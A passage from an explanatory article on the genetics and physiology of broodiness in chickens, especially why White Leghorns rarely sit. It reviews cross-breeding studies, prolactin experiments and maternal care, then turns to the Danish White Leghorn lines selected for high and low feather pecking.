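The Silkie alleles on chromosomes 1 and 8 promote sitting, as expected. On chromosome 1, the difference between hens with two Silkie copies and hens with two Leghorn copies is about 26% of the gap between the breeds. On chromosome 8, it is about 12% of the gap in early sitting. But hens with one Silkie copy sat about as little as hens with none. F1 hens have only one Silkie copy of each region, so these regions can't explain why nearly all of them sat. The dominant Silkie genes are probably elsewhere, and the study was too small to find them.

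Hens with one copy of chromosome 5 from each breed sat less than hens with two copies from either breed. Every F1 hen has this combination, yet 97% of them sat, so it can't strongly suppress sitting on its own.

Only the chromosome 8 result passed the statistical threshold for a search of the whole genome, though chromosome 5 came close. The other results met a looser standard, at which a search of this size turns up about one false result on average. Basheer and colleagues found nothing on the Z chromosome, which agrees with the bantam cross.

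### Why some Leghorn alleles promote sitting

Hens with two Leghorn copies of a locus on chromosome 18, or of one in the unplaced group E22C19W28, sat more than the others, even though Leghorns themselves never sit. Basheer and colleagues think these alleles act on laying. A hen has to lay before she can go broody, because oestrogen and progesterone from her ovary prepare her for sitting. The longer she lays, the more chances she has to find a suitable nest while her hormones are right. An allele for persistent laying could therefore make sitting more likely in a hen with a Silkie's inclination to sit, but not in a pure Leghorn.

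This idea would explain why neither region affected sitting before 30 weeks of age, when all the hens had been laying for only a short time, and why F1 hens sat slightly more often than pure Silkies. But F1 hens in the bantam cross sat less often than pure bantams, even though they also had Leghorn alleles for laying. Basheer and colleagues could not record each hen's eggs, so they could not check whether the hens with these alleles laid for longer.

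If the explanation is right, breeders who selected for egg laying also selected for some alleles that make hens more likely to sit. Selection for laying would then have reduced broodiness less efficiently than the number of eggs lost to sitting suggests.

### The thyroid genes

The regions on chromosomes 1, 5 and 8 all have some connection with thyroid hormones. The chromosome 5 region contains *TSHR*, the gene for the thyroid-stimulating hormone receptor, and *DIO2*, the gene for an enzyme that makes the active thyroid hormone T3. When the days lengthen, more of the receptor appears in a part of the pituitary gland near the base of the brain. Activating the receptor increases the supply of the enzyme, and the resulting T3 is thought to start the breeding season. The chromosome 8 region contains a related enzyme gene, *DIO1*, and the chromosome 1 region overlaps one that affected thyroid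 hormone levels in a different chicken cross. Starlings without a thyroid gland stay in breeding condition longer, so a change in this system could plausibly lengthen a hen's laying period.

The case against any particular thyroid gene is fairly strong, though. Each region is wide enough to contain many other genes. *TSHR* attracted attention because nearly all domestic chickens have a mutation in it that is much rarer in most junglefowl. But Silkies and White Leghorns both have the mutation, so it can't explain why Silkies sit and White Leghorns don't. *Large-scale genomic analysis reveals the genetic cost of chicken domestication* reports that over 90% of indigenous chickens also have it, and describes its function in chickens as unresolved. Karlsson, Svemer and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Mutation in the Thyroid Stimulating Hormone Receptor (TSHR)*, found that crossbred birds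 with two copies were less fearful, which suggests breeders could have favoured it for reasons unrelated to sitting. Another variant in the same region might still affect broodiness.

### Genome studies in hens, ducks and geese

Before whole-genome scans became cheap, researchers often tested one likely gene at a time. *The genetic effects of the dopamine D1 receptor gene* grouped Chinese hens by which versions of a dopamine receptor gene they carried. In the largest group, 51.7% of hens were broody, compared with 29.0% in the smallest, but the smallest group had only 31 hens. *Prolactin polymorpism in Nigerian chicken breeds* tested a short insertion near the prolactin gene and found no association with broodiness.

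Whole-genome scans generally point to many genes. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Genome-wide association analysis identified the involvement of MRPS22*, studied 295 Muscovy ducks that were broody for 0 to 99 days, with an average of 37. They found between 29 and 138 DNA variants associated with broodiness, depending on the measure, on many chromosomes. One variant near the gene *MRPS22* added 2.23 days to the average broody spell of about 12 days. Some of the variants may affect laying more than sitting, because the researchers identified broody ducks partly by whether they had gone five days without laying.

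The list is even longer in geese. *Population Structure and Selection Signatures of Domestication in Geese* compared broody and non-broody populations and found 695 regions that differed strongly among Chinese geese and 461 among European geese. Most of these regions may have nothing to do with broodiness, since breeds with separate histories differ in many other ways. Crossing breaks up those accidental associations. In *Whole Genome Resequencing Identifies Single-Nucleotide Polymorphism Markers of Growth and Reproduction Traits*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) crossed broody Zhedong geese with Zi geese, which hardly ever go broody. The F2 geese laid more eggs than the other groups, but that alone doesn't show which genes reduced sitting.

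A Japanese study of laying hens is more relevant to Leghorns, although its genetic result is weak. Yonetani, Nagano and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Observed Incubation Behavior on Egg Production in Laying Hens*, observed 129 commercial white layers in a free-range building and found nine that sat on eggs. Four of them, housed in their own pens and allowed to keep their eggs, sat for about 11 hours a day over 27 days, compared with 14 hours for a single Silkie. The Silkie stopped laying after 17 eggs, but the layers continued and averaged 24.5. Sitting no longer stopped egg production in these hens, so a breeder selecting only for egg numbers would have no reason to remove such hens.

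The scan compared five sitting hens with 63 others and found one marker, on chromosome 4, that barely passed the significance threshold. The researchers left out the sex chromosomes, so they could not have detected a gene on the Z. They also suspected that the hens descended from breeds that differed in broodiness, because egg companies usually produce commercial layers by crossing three or four breeds. The nine sitting hens are therefore not clear evidence that a pure White Leghorn can sit.

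### What the crosses imply about a pure Leghorn

An F1 hen that sits does not prove that Leghorns still carry the genes for sitting. She has a complete set of chromosomes from the broody breed, which could supply every gene that sitting requires, as long as her Leghorn chromosomes do not block those genes.

The backcross is a better test, because about half of each hen's genes have only Leghorn copies. Suppose White Leghorns had lost five genes essential for sitting. To sit, a backcross hen would have to inherit the bantam copy of all five, a 1 in 32 chance if the genes were on separate chromosomes. If hens with all five sat as often as the F1 did, fewer than 2% of the backcross hens would sit, or about two in 103. Six sat, so Leghorns have probably lost no more than three or four essential genes. The rest of their genes must work well enough for a hen to sit.

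Crossing in a small number of genes therefore seems to reverse the loss. Natural selection may be doing something similar on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, where storms in the 1980s and 1990s released domestic chickens that bred with junglefowl already living there. Feral hens, like wild ones, have to hatch their own eggs. *Feralisation targets different genomic loci to domestication in the chicken* (Johnsson, Gering and colleagues, 2016) reports four genomic regions that affect broodiness in a cross between junglefowl and layers, one of which overlapped a region that appeared to be under selection in the feral birds. Most of the regions under selection on Kauai differed from those that changed during domestication, so chickens may not need to undo the original changes to live wild again. But the feral birds could have inherited genes for sitting from junglefowl, so they are not evidence that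 a flock of pure Leghorns would recover the behaviour.

Losing even one essential gene could leave a pure Leghorn unable to sit. If Leghorns had no working gene for the receptor of a hormone that starts incubation, for example, a pure Leghorn would not respond to the hormone however long she kept her eggs. An F1 hen could still sit because she would have one working copy of the gene from her other parent.

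The crosses are also consistent with Leghorns having lost no essential gene. In the threshold model, many Leghorn alleles could each slightly lower the tendency to sit, until almost every hen falls below the cut-off. If the effects of different genes simply add up, the average tendency of the backcross should be midway between those of the F1 and the pure Leghorns. About 60% of F1 hens sat, which puts their average 0.25 standard deviations above the cut-off, and 5.8% of backcross hens sat, which puts their average about 1.6 below. The Leghorn average would then be about 3.4 standard deviations below the cut-off, and roughly one pure Leghorn in three thousand would sit under the same conditions, so the 28 that Romanov and colleagues tested would probably include none.

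## What hens bred not to incubate can still do

The crosses do not show whether a pure Leghorn lacks part of the mechanism needed for sitting or has the whole mechanism but a low tendency to use it. Physiologists have investigated this by working out the sequence of hormones that turns a laying hen into a sitting one, then testing individual steps in Leghorns.

### From nest visits to continuous sitting

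Incubation begins as an extension of ordinary nesting. Oestrogen and progesterone from the ovary together make a laying hen seek out a nest and sit in it. As eggs accumulate, they press against her breast, and nerves in the skin signal the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain. Cells there release vasoactive intestinal polypeptide (VIP), a chemical messenger that makes the pituitary gland secrete the hormone prolactin. Prolactin turns her visits to the nest into continuous sitting. With oestrogen, it also clears the feathers from her breast and increases the blood supply there, so her skin warms the eggs better and probably senses them better too.

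While prolactin is high, the hypothalamus releases less of the hormone that makes the pituitary secrete luteinising hormone (LH). Without enough LH, the ovary shrinks and the hen stops laying. Her oestrogen and progesterone then fall, so the hormones that started her broodiness are scarce for most of the time she sits.

Blocking the hormonal signals behind incubation stops it. In a 1990s project led by Kiyoshi Shimada of Nagoya University and summarised in the Japanese grants database KAKEN, antibodies against VIP sharply lowered prolactin in turkeys and chickens and inhibited incubation. Prolactin also falls when a keeper moves a sitting hen to a cage without a nest. After 72 hours there, about 90% of bantams never go back to sitting, and turkeys do not resume after five days. This is presumably why Hubbard's treatment of five to seven days in a pen without a nest works.

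Prolactin may not be the only thing that keeps a hen sitting. Shimada's team removed newly hatched chicks from the nests of chabo, a Japanese bantam. Hens separated from their chicks for 24 hours began to incubate again, but those separated for 72 hours did not, although prolactin had fallen in both groups. The team suspected that another factor preserved the readiness to sit for about a day.

Prolactin also depends on the ovarian hormones that come before it. In *Hormonal Induction of Incubation Behavior in Ovariectomized Female Turkeys* (1986), El Halawani, Silsby and colleagues gave turkeys without ovaries oestrogen, progesterone and sheep prolactin, alone and in combination. The ovarian hormones raised the birds' own prolactin. A 2021 review, *Uncovering the Sex-Specific Endocrine Responses to Reproduction and Parental Care*, concludes that prolactin starts incubation in birds only when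 it acts alongside oestrogen and progesterone.

Recent studies measure which genes become more or less active when a hen starts to sit. In *Pituitary transcriptome profile from laying period to incubation period*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2024) compared the pituitaries of three laying and three sitting hens of a very broody Chinese breed, the Changshun, and found 2,089 genes that differed in activity. The prolactin gene was among the most active in sitting hens, and a dopamine receptor gene was one of five that seemed central to the change. That fits the older physiology, because in birds dopamine stimulates the cells that release VIP. In *Ovarian Transcriptome Profile from Egg-Laying Period to Incubation Period*, Chen and Wen (2025) found 1,650 such genes in the ovaries of the same breed, 1,221 of them less active in sitting hens. The sitting hens' ovaries had none of the large follicles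 that become eggs. *PRSS23 Promotes Ovarian Follicular Atresia in Wuding Chickens* (2026) identified a gene in another broody breed that becomes more active in the ovary during broodiness and helps to break those follicles down.

These studies describe the change in detail but are weak evidence of what Leghorns have lost. The sitting Changshun hens had been on the nest for at least a week, so many of the differences must result from sitting, fasting and not laying. The whole chain also works in Changshun hens, so studying them can't show where it fails in Leghorns.

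### Where the chain breaks in Leghorns

The most direct test is to give a Leghorn the hormone it might be missing. Riddle, Bates and Lahr (1935), in *Prolactin induces broodiness in fowl*, injected prolactin into laying hens. Hens of broody breeds went broody, but hens of non-broody breeds and cocks of a broody breed became only partly broody. Byerly and Burrows (1936), summarizing these results in *Studies of Prolactin in the Fowl Pituitary*, wrote that the partly broody birds usually clucked without nesting.

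A shortage of prolactin therefore can't be the only thing that stops a Leghorn hen from sitting. If it were, the injections should have made her sit like a hen of a broody breed. The cocks probably failed to nest because they lacked a hen's levels of oestrogen and progesterone, but a Leghorn hen in full lay has plenty of both. Prolactin apparently acts on her brain to make her cluck but not to make her sit.

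In a contrary report, *The Inheritance of Productivity in Farm Live Stock* states that the Edinburgh geneticist F. A. E. Crew used extracts from his laboratory to produce "the typical behaviour of broodiness" in Leghorns, even in young hens that were not yet sexually mature. If Crew's hens sat on eggs, that would prove that a pure Leghorn can still do so. But the account omits the number of hens and whether they sat or only clucked. The immature hens may only have clucked, since they would have had little oestrogen or progesterone of their own, and Riddle's cocks showed that a bird can cluck without a hen's ovarian hormones. However, a crude extract may have contained other hormones that stimulated the ovary, in which case Crew gave his hens a more complete treatment than Riddle did.

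Later researchers had trouble getting prolactin to work even in birds that normally sit. In 1980 Opel and Proudman reported that mammalian prolactin failed to induce incubation in chickens and turkeys. Other teams then succeeded with sheep prolactin in bantams and turkeys, so the result seems to depend on the dose, the preparation and the state of the bird. This weakens any conclusion from a single failure in Leghorns, though it affects Riddle's comparison less because his hens of broody breeds did respond to the injections. Even so, a dose just large enough to make a broody breed sit might only make a less sensitive breed cluck. Price's idea of a raised threshold would then apply to the hormone itself, and a larger dose might make a Leghorn sit.

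Sensitivity to prolactin may be heritable. Yamashina (1952), in *Studies on the Elimination of Broodiness in Domestic Fowl*, classed Plymouth Rock cocks as broody or non-broody by how they reacted to prolactin injections, and recorded whether their daughters sat. None of the six daughters of non-broody cocks and non-broody or slightly broody hens went broody. One of the three daughters of a non-broody cock and a strongly broody hen did, as did all three daughters of a broody cock and a broody hen. Only the last two crosses are of much use for comparing the cocks, because the mothers in both were broody, and three daughters from each cross are far too few for a firm conclusion. The method would have been useful to breeders if it was reliable, since cocks are otherwise hard to judge.

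Leghorns also seem to have less prolactin to begin with. Byerly and Burrows measured the hormone using young pigeons, whose crop lining thickens in response to it. They implanted a chicken's pituitary over a pigeon's crop and scored the reaction, with 1 for the smallest visible response and 2 for one about twice as large. All the hens that supplied pituitaries were non-sitting at the time.

| Source of the pituitary | Birds | Average response |
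|---|---|---|
| Laying hens that had gone broody the year before | 21 | 3.0 |
| Laying hens of flocks with little broodiness | 21 | 1.2 |
| Cocks from crosses with many broody hens | 10 | 1.5 |
| Cocks of flocks with little broodiness | 15 | 1.1 |

The second group contained fourteen Rhode Island Reds, which averaged 1.5, and seven White Leghorns, which averaged 0.6. In nine further tests, Byerly and Burrows put a pituitary of each kind on opposite sides of the same pigeon's crop. The broody hen's pituitary had the stronger effect in eight tests and tied in the other. If the two kinds were equally potent, the same kind would have the stronger effect in all eight decided tests less than 1% of the time. But the broody hens were all crossbreds in their second laying year, so breed or age could account for part of the difference. A crop test also can't show whether a pituitary contains little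 prolactin because it makes little or because it releases it quickly.

Ohkubo and colleagues (1998), in *Prolactin Receptor Gene-Expression in the Brain and Peripheral-Tissues*, found that White Leghorns released prolactin in response to VIP, so their pituitaries can respond to this signal. They also found that Leghorns and bantams made similar amounts of the messenger RNA for the prolactin receptor in the relevant parts of the brain. Shimada's project found no difference between Leghorns and chabo in where the brain makes this RNA. Leghorn prolactin also appears to work normally, since prolactin made from the White Leghorn gene acts on pigeon crops about as strongly as turkey prolactin does.

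Ohkubo and colleagues cut the DNA with four enzymes and compared the sizes of the fragments, so they could only have detected large changes in the receptor gene. They could have missed a change of a single DNA letter that altered how the receptor works. The mapping experiment by Basheer and colleagues makes this less likely, because they found no region affecting incubation on the Z chromosome, which carries the receptor gene, or on chromosome 2, which carries the prolactin gene.

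That leaves two plausible explanations. Contact with eggs may not make a Leghorn's hypothalamus release enough VIP, which would explain why her pituitary contains so little prolactin even though it can respond to VIP. Or the brain cells that carry prolactin receptors may not relay the signal, which would explain why injected hens clucked but did not nest. Both could be true, especially as the bantam cross pointed to at least three genes. Hens with a Leghorn mother and a Silkie father readily incubate, so one set of chromosomes from a broody parent is enough to supply whatever is missing.

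### Whether a Leghorn wants to sit

Hens that cluck but don't nest are mild evidence that Leghorns retain no hidden urge to sit. If selection had removed the ability to sit but not the urge, a Leghorn with high prolactin should look for a nest and try unsuccessfully to settle on it. Clucking alone looks more like a fragment of broodiness than a frustrated attempt at it. But Riddle and his colleagues were trying to induce broodiness and didn't measure how much the hens wanted to sit.

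A weighted door can measure how strongly a hen wants to reach a nest. The experimenter puts the hen on one side and the nest on the other, makes the door heavier from trial to trial, and records the heaviest door she will push open. This weight can then be compared with the weight she will push to reach food after a known time without any. In 1994 Bertrand used a weighted door to test hens' wish to return to the nest. No one seems to have published such a test of a non-broody breed. This is a serious gap, because the test is the most direct way to find out whether breeding removed the motivation as well as the behaviour.

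A test on Leghorns would have to avoid the period shortly before laying, when every hen wants a nest. The birds would also need several days' contact with a full clutch beforehand, since eggs set off the hormones that make a hen sit. Bantams kept in the same pens would show whether the conditions could produce the urge to sit. The most informative birds would be Leghorns that had received prolactin and were clucking. If they pushed no harder than untreated Leghorns, breeding would probably have removed the wish to sit as well as the behaviour. If they pushed as hard as bantams and then left the nest again, they would still have the urge to sit but be unable to satisfy it.

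A sitting hen's motivation to incubate is strong enough to override hunger. *Hypothalamic Agouti-Related Peptide mRNA is Elevated During Natural and Stress-Induced Anorexia* (2015) compared twelve crossbred Leghorn and Silkie hens that had a nest box, nesting material and eggs with twelve that had only an upturned box they could not enter. All the hens always had food available. Hens that incubate eat much less, but their brains produce more of the messenger RNA for a peptide that stimulates eating. The sitting hen therefore seems to fast despite a signal to eat. If a Leghorn had a motivation that strong, it should be easy to detect.

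The question matters most when a Leghorn in a barn or garden finds a full nest. In a cage, her eggs roll away before contact with them can raise her prolactin, so the urge to incubate probably never begins, whatever her genes.

### Caring for chicks without having sat

Hens that have never sat on eggs can still look after chicks. Hens cluck to chicks as well as while sitting on eggs. Researchers induce care of chicks by confining a hen with newly hatched ones. This works on hens whether or not they are laying, and even on cocks, whereas incubation can develop only in a hen with an active ovary.

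In *Effects of Exposure to Chicks on Maternal Behaviour in Domestic Chickens*, Richard-Yris and Leboucher put chicks into hens' cages at the start of the day. The hens avoided or attacked the chicks at first, and responded maternally only after about 24 hours. In *Hormones and maternal behaviour in domestic hens*, ten hens with no experience of chicks lost their aggression and began to mother them. After 13 days, the hens' ovarian hormones had dropped sharply and they had almost stopped laying. *Induction of Maternal-Behavior and Some Hormonal and Physiological Correlates* found that the change took longer in hens that were laying than in those that were not, and that full maternal behaviour coincided with a pause in laying.

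Richard-Yris and Leboucher (1987), in *Influence of age of chicks on maternal behaviour in domestic hens*, found that inexperienced hens accepted newly hatched chicks sooner than eight-day-old ones. When the researchers later replaced older chicks with new hatchlings, all the hens cared for them immediately and spent much of their time covering them with their bodies. In *Responses to Successive Tests of Induction of Maternal-Behavior in Hens*, hens met chicks in three separate series of tests, but repetition did not make them quicker to respond. Clucking and tolerance of contact emerged gradually each time, with no general improvement or decline.

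Hens that have been sitting on eggs respond to chicks much faster. *Maternal behaviour in domestic hens* describes ten sitting hens, of a strain called Vedette or JV15, that brooded chicks and called to them as soon as the researchers put the chicks in the nest. Incubation normally prepares a hen to care for chicks, so if she hasn't incubated, the chicks themselves have to trigger her maternal behaviour.

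The best evidence that sitting and chick care can vary independently comes from a comparison within one strain. Some Vedette hens sit for short spells during the laying period and others never do. *Tendency to Display Spontaneous Incubation Does Not Affect Maternal Responsiveness* exposed both kinds to chicks when the hens were 63 weeks old. Maternal responsiveness varied a great deal between individuals, but hens that had sat were no more responsive as a group than hens that had not. If the same inherited tendency governed both behaviours, the hens that had sat should have been more responsive to the chicks.

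Hormone measurements suggest why these hens can still care for chicks. Most of them had a long-lasting fall in LH as they became maternal, but their prolactin did not change. *Influence of stimuli from chicks on behavior and concentrations of plasma prolactin* found that physical contact with chicks was enough to switch a sitting hen to brooding and lower her prolactin immediately, whether or not her eggs were still there. Hens therefore care for chicks even when their prolactin is low, so a breeder could weaken a hen's prolactin response to eggs, or her brain's response to prolactin, without damaging her care of chicks.

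Breeders also had no reason to select against chick care. A hen that sits on eggs lays fewer of them, and the farmer sees it happen. Hens confined with chicks also nearly stop laying, but chicks hatch in incubators and grow up in separate houses, so a laying hen never meets one. Hens that would care for chicks therefore lay as well as hens that wouldn't. Chick care would erode only through selection on genes it shares with other traits or through random change over many generations.

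The behaviour of Vedette hens makes it likely that selection against sitting removes only one part of maternal behaviour. It doesn't prove that White Leghorns mother chicks equally well, because Vedettes are not Leghorns and some of them still sit. The hens' initial hostility is also relevant to welfare. A hen that attacks the first chicks she meets evidently did not already want them, so a laying hen that never sees a chick is probably not frustrated by the lack of one.

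### Whether modern chicks still respond to a mother

Selection could also have changed how chicks respond to a mother. Hewlett and Nordquist (2019), in *Effects of Maternal Care During Rearing in White Leghorn and Brown Nick*, raised chicks of these two commercial strains in four pens, with five of each strain per pen. Two of the pens also held a broody Silkie hen for the first five weeks. Between 3 and 12 weeks of age, the researchers tested the chicks' fear, their interest in food and company, and their memory of which of nine cups they had already visited while collecting pieces of grape.

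Having a mother made very little difference to how chicks behaved in an open arena. Mothered and unmothered chicks waited equally long before walking, crossed similar numbers of lines and gave similar numbers of distress calls. The strains differed clearly, with Leghorns starting to walk sooner and calling more. Hewlett and Nordquist suggested that breeders had inadvertently selected commercial chicks to respond less to maternal care.

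Their experiment can't confirm that idea because it included no junglefowl or unselected breed for comparison, and the effect might have been just as small in those birds. With only two foster mothers, the researchers also couldn't separate the effect of having a mother from differences between the pens or between the two hens. Because they ran 330 tests, they needed a strict statistical threshold, which would have hidden modest effects in groups of ten. They also cite an earlier study in which brooded chicks from a line derived from White Leghorns were bolder and more exploratory than unbrooded ones, so at least some Leghorn chicks do respond to a mother.

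### Quail that incubate in planted pens

Japanese quail, small relatives of the chicken kept for eggs and research, show that ordinary housing can give a misleading picture of what birds are able to do. In cages, domestic quail court, mate, lay and sometimes start a nest, but they hardly ever incubate. For *Nesting and Parental Behavior in Domestic Common Quail* (1976), Orcutt and Orcutt moved pairs into pens of about 18 square metres with a dirt floor, grasses and shrubs. Each pair had its own pen and could see another pair through a mesh wall. The birds had natural daylight and live insects to eat.

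Two hens completed the whole cycle. At first they scattered eggs around the pen, as caged quail do. Then each hen scraped a hollow among dry grass and laid one egg a day in it, ten in one nest and eight in the other. They sat on the eggs for 16½ to 17 days, leaving several times a day for 7 to 20 minutes, and both seemed to develop brood patches. One rolled stray eggs into her nest from 30 and 60 centimetres away. Every egg laid in the nests hatched. The hens brooded the chicks, warned them of disturbances and called them to food until they could feed themselves at about eleven days old.

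Neither hen could have learned this behaviour from a mother. The Orcutts got their stock from a colony at Cornell University, hatched their own birds in incubators and reared them on wire floors. The birds had no chance to practise the complete sequence, yet they performed it when the surroundings were right. Hormones can also bring out part of it. McCollam and Schein reported in 1974 that hormones could induce broodiness in laboratory quail.

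Two hens are a small sample, and other pairs in the same pens failed. Some of the failures may have had social causes. In an earlier attempt with single pairs in pens, males harassed the sitting females so much that the females gave up within three or four days. The males in the successful pairs kept away from the nest, though one hen still attacked her mate so persistently that the Orcutts removed him after the chicks hatched.

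Price's explanation holds for quail, and the cage accounts for much of what looks like a lost behaviour. The same may not apply to Leghorns. The quail came from a line that Cornell bred at random, without choosing the best layers, whereas breeders had selected Leghorns for eggs for many generations. The trial by Romanov and colleagues also kept Leghorns and bantams in the same kind of pens, a comparison the quail never had. Most of the bantams sat and no Leghorn did, so the difference between those breeds lies in the hens and not in the housing. A Leghorn might still sit if she had a quiet pen with thick cover and a clutch of her own, and such a pen would be a better test than a floor pen shared with other hens.

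## The Danish lines bred for and against feather pecking

Broodiness had almost gone from the Leghorn before anyone measured it, so nobody can say how quickly selection removed it. Selection on feather pecking is much better documented. In 1996 researchers at the Danish Institute of Agricultural Sciences began breeding two lines from one stock of White Leghorns, one to feather-peck more and the other less, and filmed the hens of each generation.

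Feather pecking probably survived the breeding that removed broodiness because it doesn't show in a hen's own egg record. A broody hen stops laying, but a feather pecker keeps laying while her victims suffer the damage. Breeders also often measure egg production in individually caged hens (Jones and Hocking, 1999, *Genetic selection for poultry behaviour*), and these hens have no flockmates to peck.

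### Gentle and severe pecking

Feather pecking has a gentle and a severe form. A gentle pecker nibbles at another hen's feathers, often many times in a row, and the other hen usually ignores her. A severe pecker pecks hard, usually only once or twice, and may pull a feather out. Her victim moves away or retaliates. Daigle, Rodenburg and colleagues (2015), in *Individual Consistency of Feather Pecking Behavior in Laying Hens*, distinguish both forms from aggressive pecking, which hens use to establish and keep their rank. An aggressive pecker raises her head and stabs at another bird, usually at its head.

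Severe pecking causes most of the harm. Losing a feather this way is painful, and a hen with bare patches loses heat and has to eat more. According to *The Dual-Purpose Hen as a Chance*, hens often go on to peck at the bare skin and sometimes at the tissue beneath it, which can end in cannibalism. The damage also attracts more pecking. In an experiment described in *Relevance of state–behaviour feedbacks for animal welfare*, McAdie and Keeling damaged some hens' feathers, and other hens pecked severely at the damaged feathers more than at intact ones.

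Farmers have no reliable way to prevent feather pecking. Cronin (2020), in *Causes of feather pecking and subsequent welfare issues for the laying hen*, reports that outbreaks occur in every kind of poultry housing and are unpredictable and hard to stop. Trimming the hens' beaks reduces the damage, but Jones and Hocking warn that it can cause chronic pain. Keeping hens in very dim light reduces pecking but can deform their eyes. Jones and Hocking reported growing agreement that breeding against feather pecking was probably the most effective solution, although they wanted breeders to combine it with better housing.

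The most widely held theory is that feather pecking is foraging directed at feathers instead of the ground. If so, a line that pecks fewer feathers may still have its full urge to forage.

### The breeding design

*Divergent selection on feather pecking behaviour in laying hens (Gallus gallus domesticus)* (Kjaer, Sørensen and Su, 2001) started from a flock that the institute had bred at random since 1970. The researchers filmed 123 hens at 68 weeks of age and estimated a breeding value for each hen and for 25 of their brothers. A breeding value predicts how much a bird's genes will make its offspring differ from the offspring of randomly chosen parents. The calculation uses records from relatives as well as the bird's own, so the researchers could rank cocks by how much their sisters pecked.

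The 30 hens and 10 cocks with the highest breeding values founded the high line, and the 30 hens and 10 cocks with the lowest founded the low line. Selection on males was weak in this first round because 20 of the 25 cocks became fathers. In later generations the researchers selected more strictly, choosing about 30 of 200 hens and 8 of 55 cocks in each line.

Chicks of both lines grew up together in floor pens. At 18 weeks the young hens moved to cages, four hens of the same line to a cage. For the test, the researchers put them in pens of two metres by four, in mixed groups of about 20 with roughly equal numbers from each line. They gave the hens 7 to 12 days to settle, then filmed them for three hours. Because both lines shared every pen, differences in light, feed or temperature between pens could not explain a difference between the lines.

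The researchers selected hens by their number of feather-pecking bouts rather than single pecks. A bout is an unbroken series of pecks by one hen at the same body part of the same bird. A hen that nibbles thirty times in a row at one neighbour's tail scores one bout, while a hen that tugs once at each of three neighbours scores three. If the researchers had counted single pecks, they would have selected mostly gentle peckers for the high line.

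In generation 1, the researchers had to breed from control-stock males because of an error in handling the young males of the two lines. Both lines then received half their genes from the same unselected population, so any new difference between them had to come from their mothers.

### Results of the first three generations

After one round of selection the lines had not separated. The low line in generation 1 averaged slightly more pecking bouts than the high line, 2.82 against 2.42 in three hours. Age may be part of the reason, because the researchers judged the founders at 68 weeks but tested their daughters at about 35. Earlier work on Leghorns estimated the genetic correlation between pecking at 38 and 69 weeks at only about 0.5, so many of the genes that make an older hen peck have less effect on a younger one.

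The lines separated in generation 2 and moved much further apart in generation 3.

| Measure | Generation 2, low line | Generation 2, high line | Generation 3, low line | Generation 3, high line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feather-pecking bouts per hen per hour | 1.37 | 3.10 | 0.63 | 4.56 |
| Feather pecks per hen per hour | 3.58 | 7.04 | 2.51 | 13.9 |
| Gentle feather pecks per hen per hour | 1.13 | 2.11 | 0.87 | 4.94 |
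| Hens seen feather pecking in three hours | 56% | 67% | 49% | 75% |
| Aggressive bouts per hen per hour | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

By generation 3 the high line performed seven times as many bouts of feather pecking as the low line. Kjaer and colleagues tested the differences by comparing the two lines within each of 22 pens. This is stricter than treating every hen as independent, since hens in the same pen affect one another.

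Selecting on bouts hardly changed the balance between gentle and severe pecking, although the researchers had expected it to shift from gentle to severe. Gentle pecks made up about a third of all feather pecks in both lines and both generations. Selection seems to have raised or lowered both kinds of pecking together. The measure was crude, though, because they classed pecks as gentle only if they came in a bout of ten or more, so a hen that nibbled five times and stopped did not count as a gentle pecker.

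Aggressive pecking did not differ significantly between the lines in either generation. Low-line hens therefore fought as much as the others but pecked feathers less, so it is unlikely that selection had simply made them sluggish or inclined to avoid company. It also means that a breeder can reduce feather pecking without changing how often hens fight over rank.

The hens' plumage provides a separate check, because the researchers scored it before the test, while each cage still held birds of only one line. On a scale from 5 (almost bare) to 20 (almost fully feathered), generation 3 hens averaged 19.7 in the low line and 18.5 in the high line. The low line scored better on all five parts of the body. The gap was small, but the hens were only 26 weeks old, and plumage damage builds up as hens age. The evidence from generation 2 was mixed, with better-feathered breasts in the low line among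 hens from the first hatch but in the high line among those from the second.

### How unevenly hens share the pecking

An average of 0.63 bouts an hour could mean that every low-line hen pecked a little or that a few pecked a lot. A calculation that Kjaer and colleagues did not make can help to distinguish the two. At 0.63 bouts an hour, a hen performs 1.89 bouts in three hours on average. Suppose that all low-line hens pecked at this rate and that their bouts came at random moments. The share of hens with no bouts at all would then be:

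e^(−1.89) ≈ 0.15

About 15% of the hens should have shown no feather pecking, but 51% showed none. In the high line, the same assumption gives 13.68 bouts per hen and almost no hens without a bout, but 25% showed none. A minority of hens must have done much of the pecking.

*Variance Components and Selection Response for Feather-Pecking Behavior in Laying Hens* (Su, Kjaer and Sørensen, 2005) analysed five generations of the experiment and reported the variation between hens as well as the averages.

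| Generation | Low line: average bouts in three hours | Low line: standard deviation | High line: average bouts in three hours | High line: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.82 | 6.15 | 2.42 | 5.31 |
| 2 | 4.12 | 12.3 | 9.08 | 24.54 |
| 3 | 2.02 | 5.63 | 13.13 | 39.23 |
| 4 | 1.84 | 4.96 | 4.88 | 7.76 |
| 5 | 1.13 | 1.86 | 6.03 | 13.36 |

If all hens within each line had pecked at random at the same rate, the standard deviations in generation 3 would have been about 1.4 in the low line and 3.6 in the high line. The actual standard deviations were so much larger that at least one high-line hen must have performed about 130 bouts in three hours, and at least one low-line hen 18 or more. That low-line hen pecked more than the average high-line hen. Three generations of selection had made heavy peckers rarer but had not eliminated them.

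The two lines differed more in how often the peckers pecked than in how many hens pecked. Dividing each line's average bouts per hen by its share of peckers gives about 3.9 bouts per pecking hen in the low line and 18.2 in the high line, nearly five times as many. The high line's share of peckers was only one and a half times the low line's.

The half of the low line that was not seen pecking may still have had the behaviour, because a hen's bouts may come in bursts and three hours of film can easily fall between them. Daigle and colleagues observed a different strain, the White Shaver, for an hour at each of five ages between 21 and 37 weeks. They sorted the hens by whether they gave severe pecks, received them, did both or did neither. Between 48% and 73% of the hens gave severe pecks at any one age, and 53.8% had no consistent category over the study. Only 3.9% consistently did neither,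 so a hen that gives no severe pecks in one session may well give them a few weeks later.

### Why the high line changed more

Over the first three generations, feather pecking rose by about 1.0 bout per hen per hour each generation in the high line and fell by about 0.3 in the low line. The low line changed less partly because a hen can't peck fewer than zero times. Selection also weakens as more low-line hens reach zero, just as culling does once few hens in a flock go broody. To choose between hens with the same score, the breeder then has only their sisters' records.

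Kjaer and colleagues also pointed to an effect of scale. When hens in a line vary more, the chosen parents can differ more from the line's average. The high line's standard deviation in generation 3 was about seven times the low line's, so with equal heritability and equally strict selection, its number of feather-pecking bouts should change much more.

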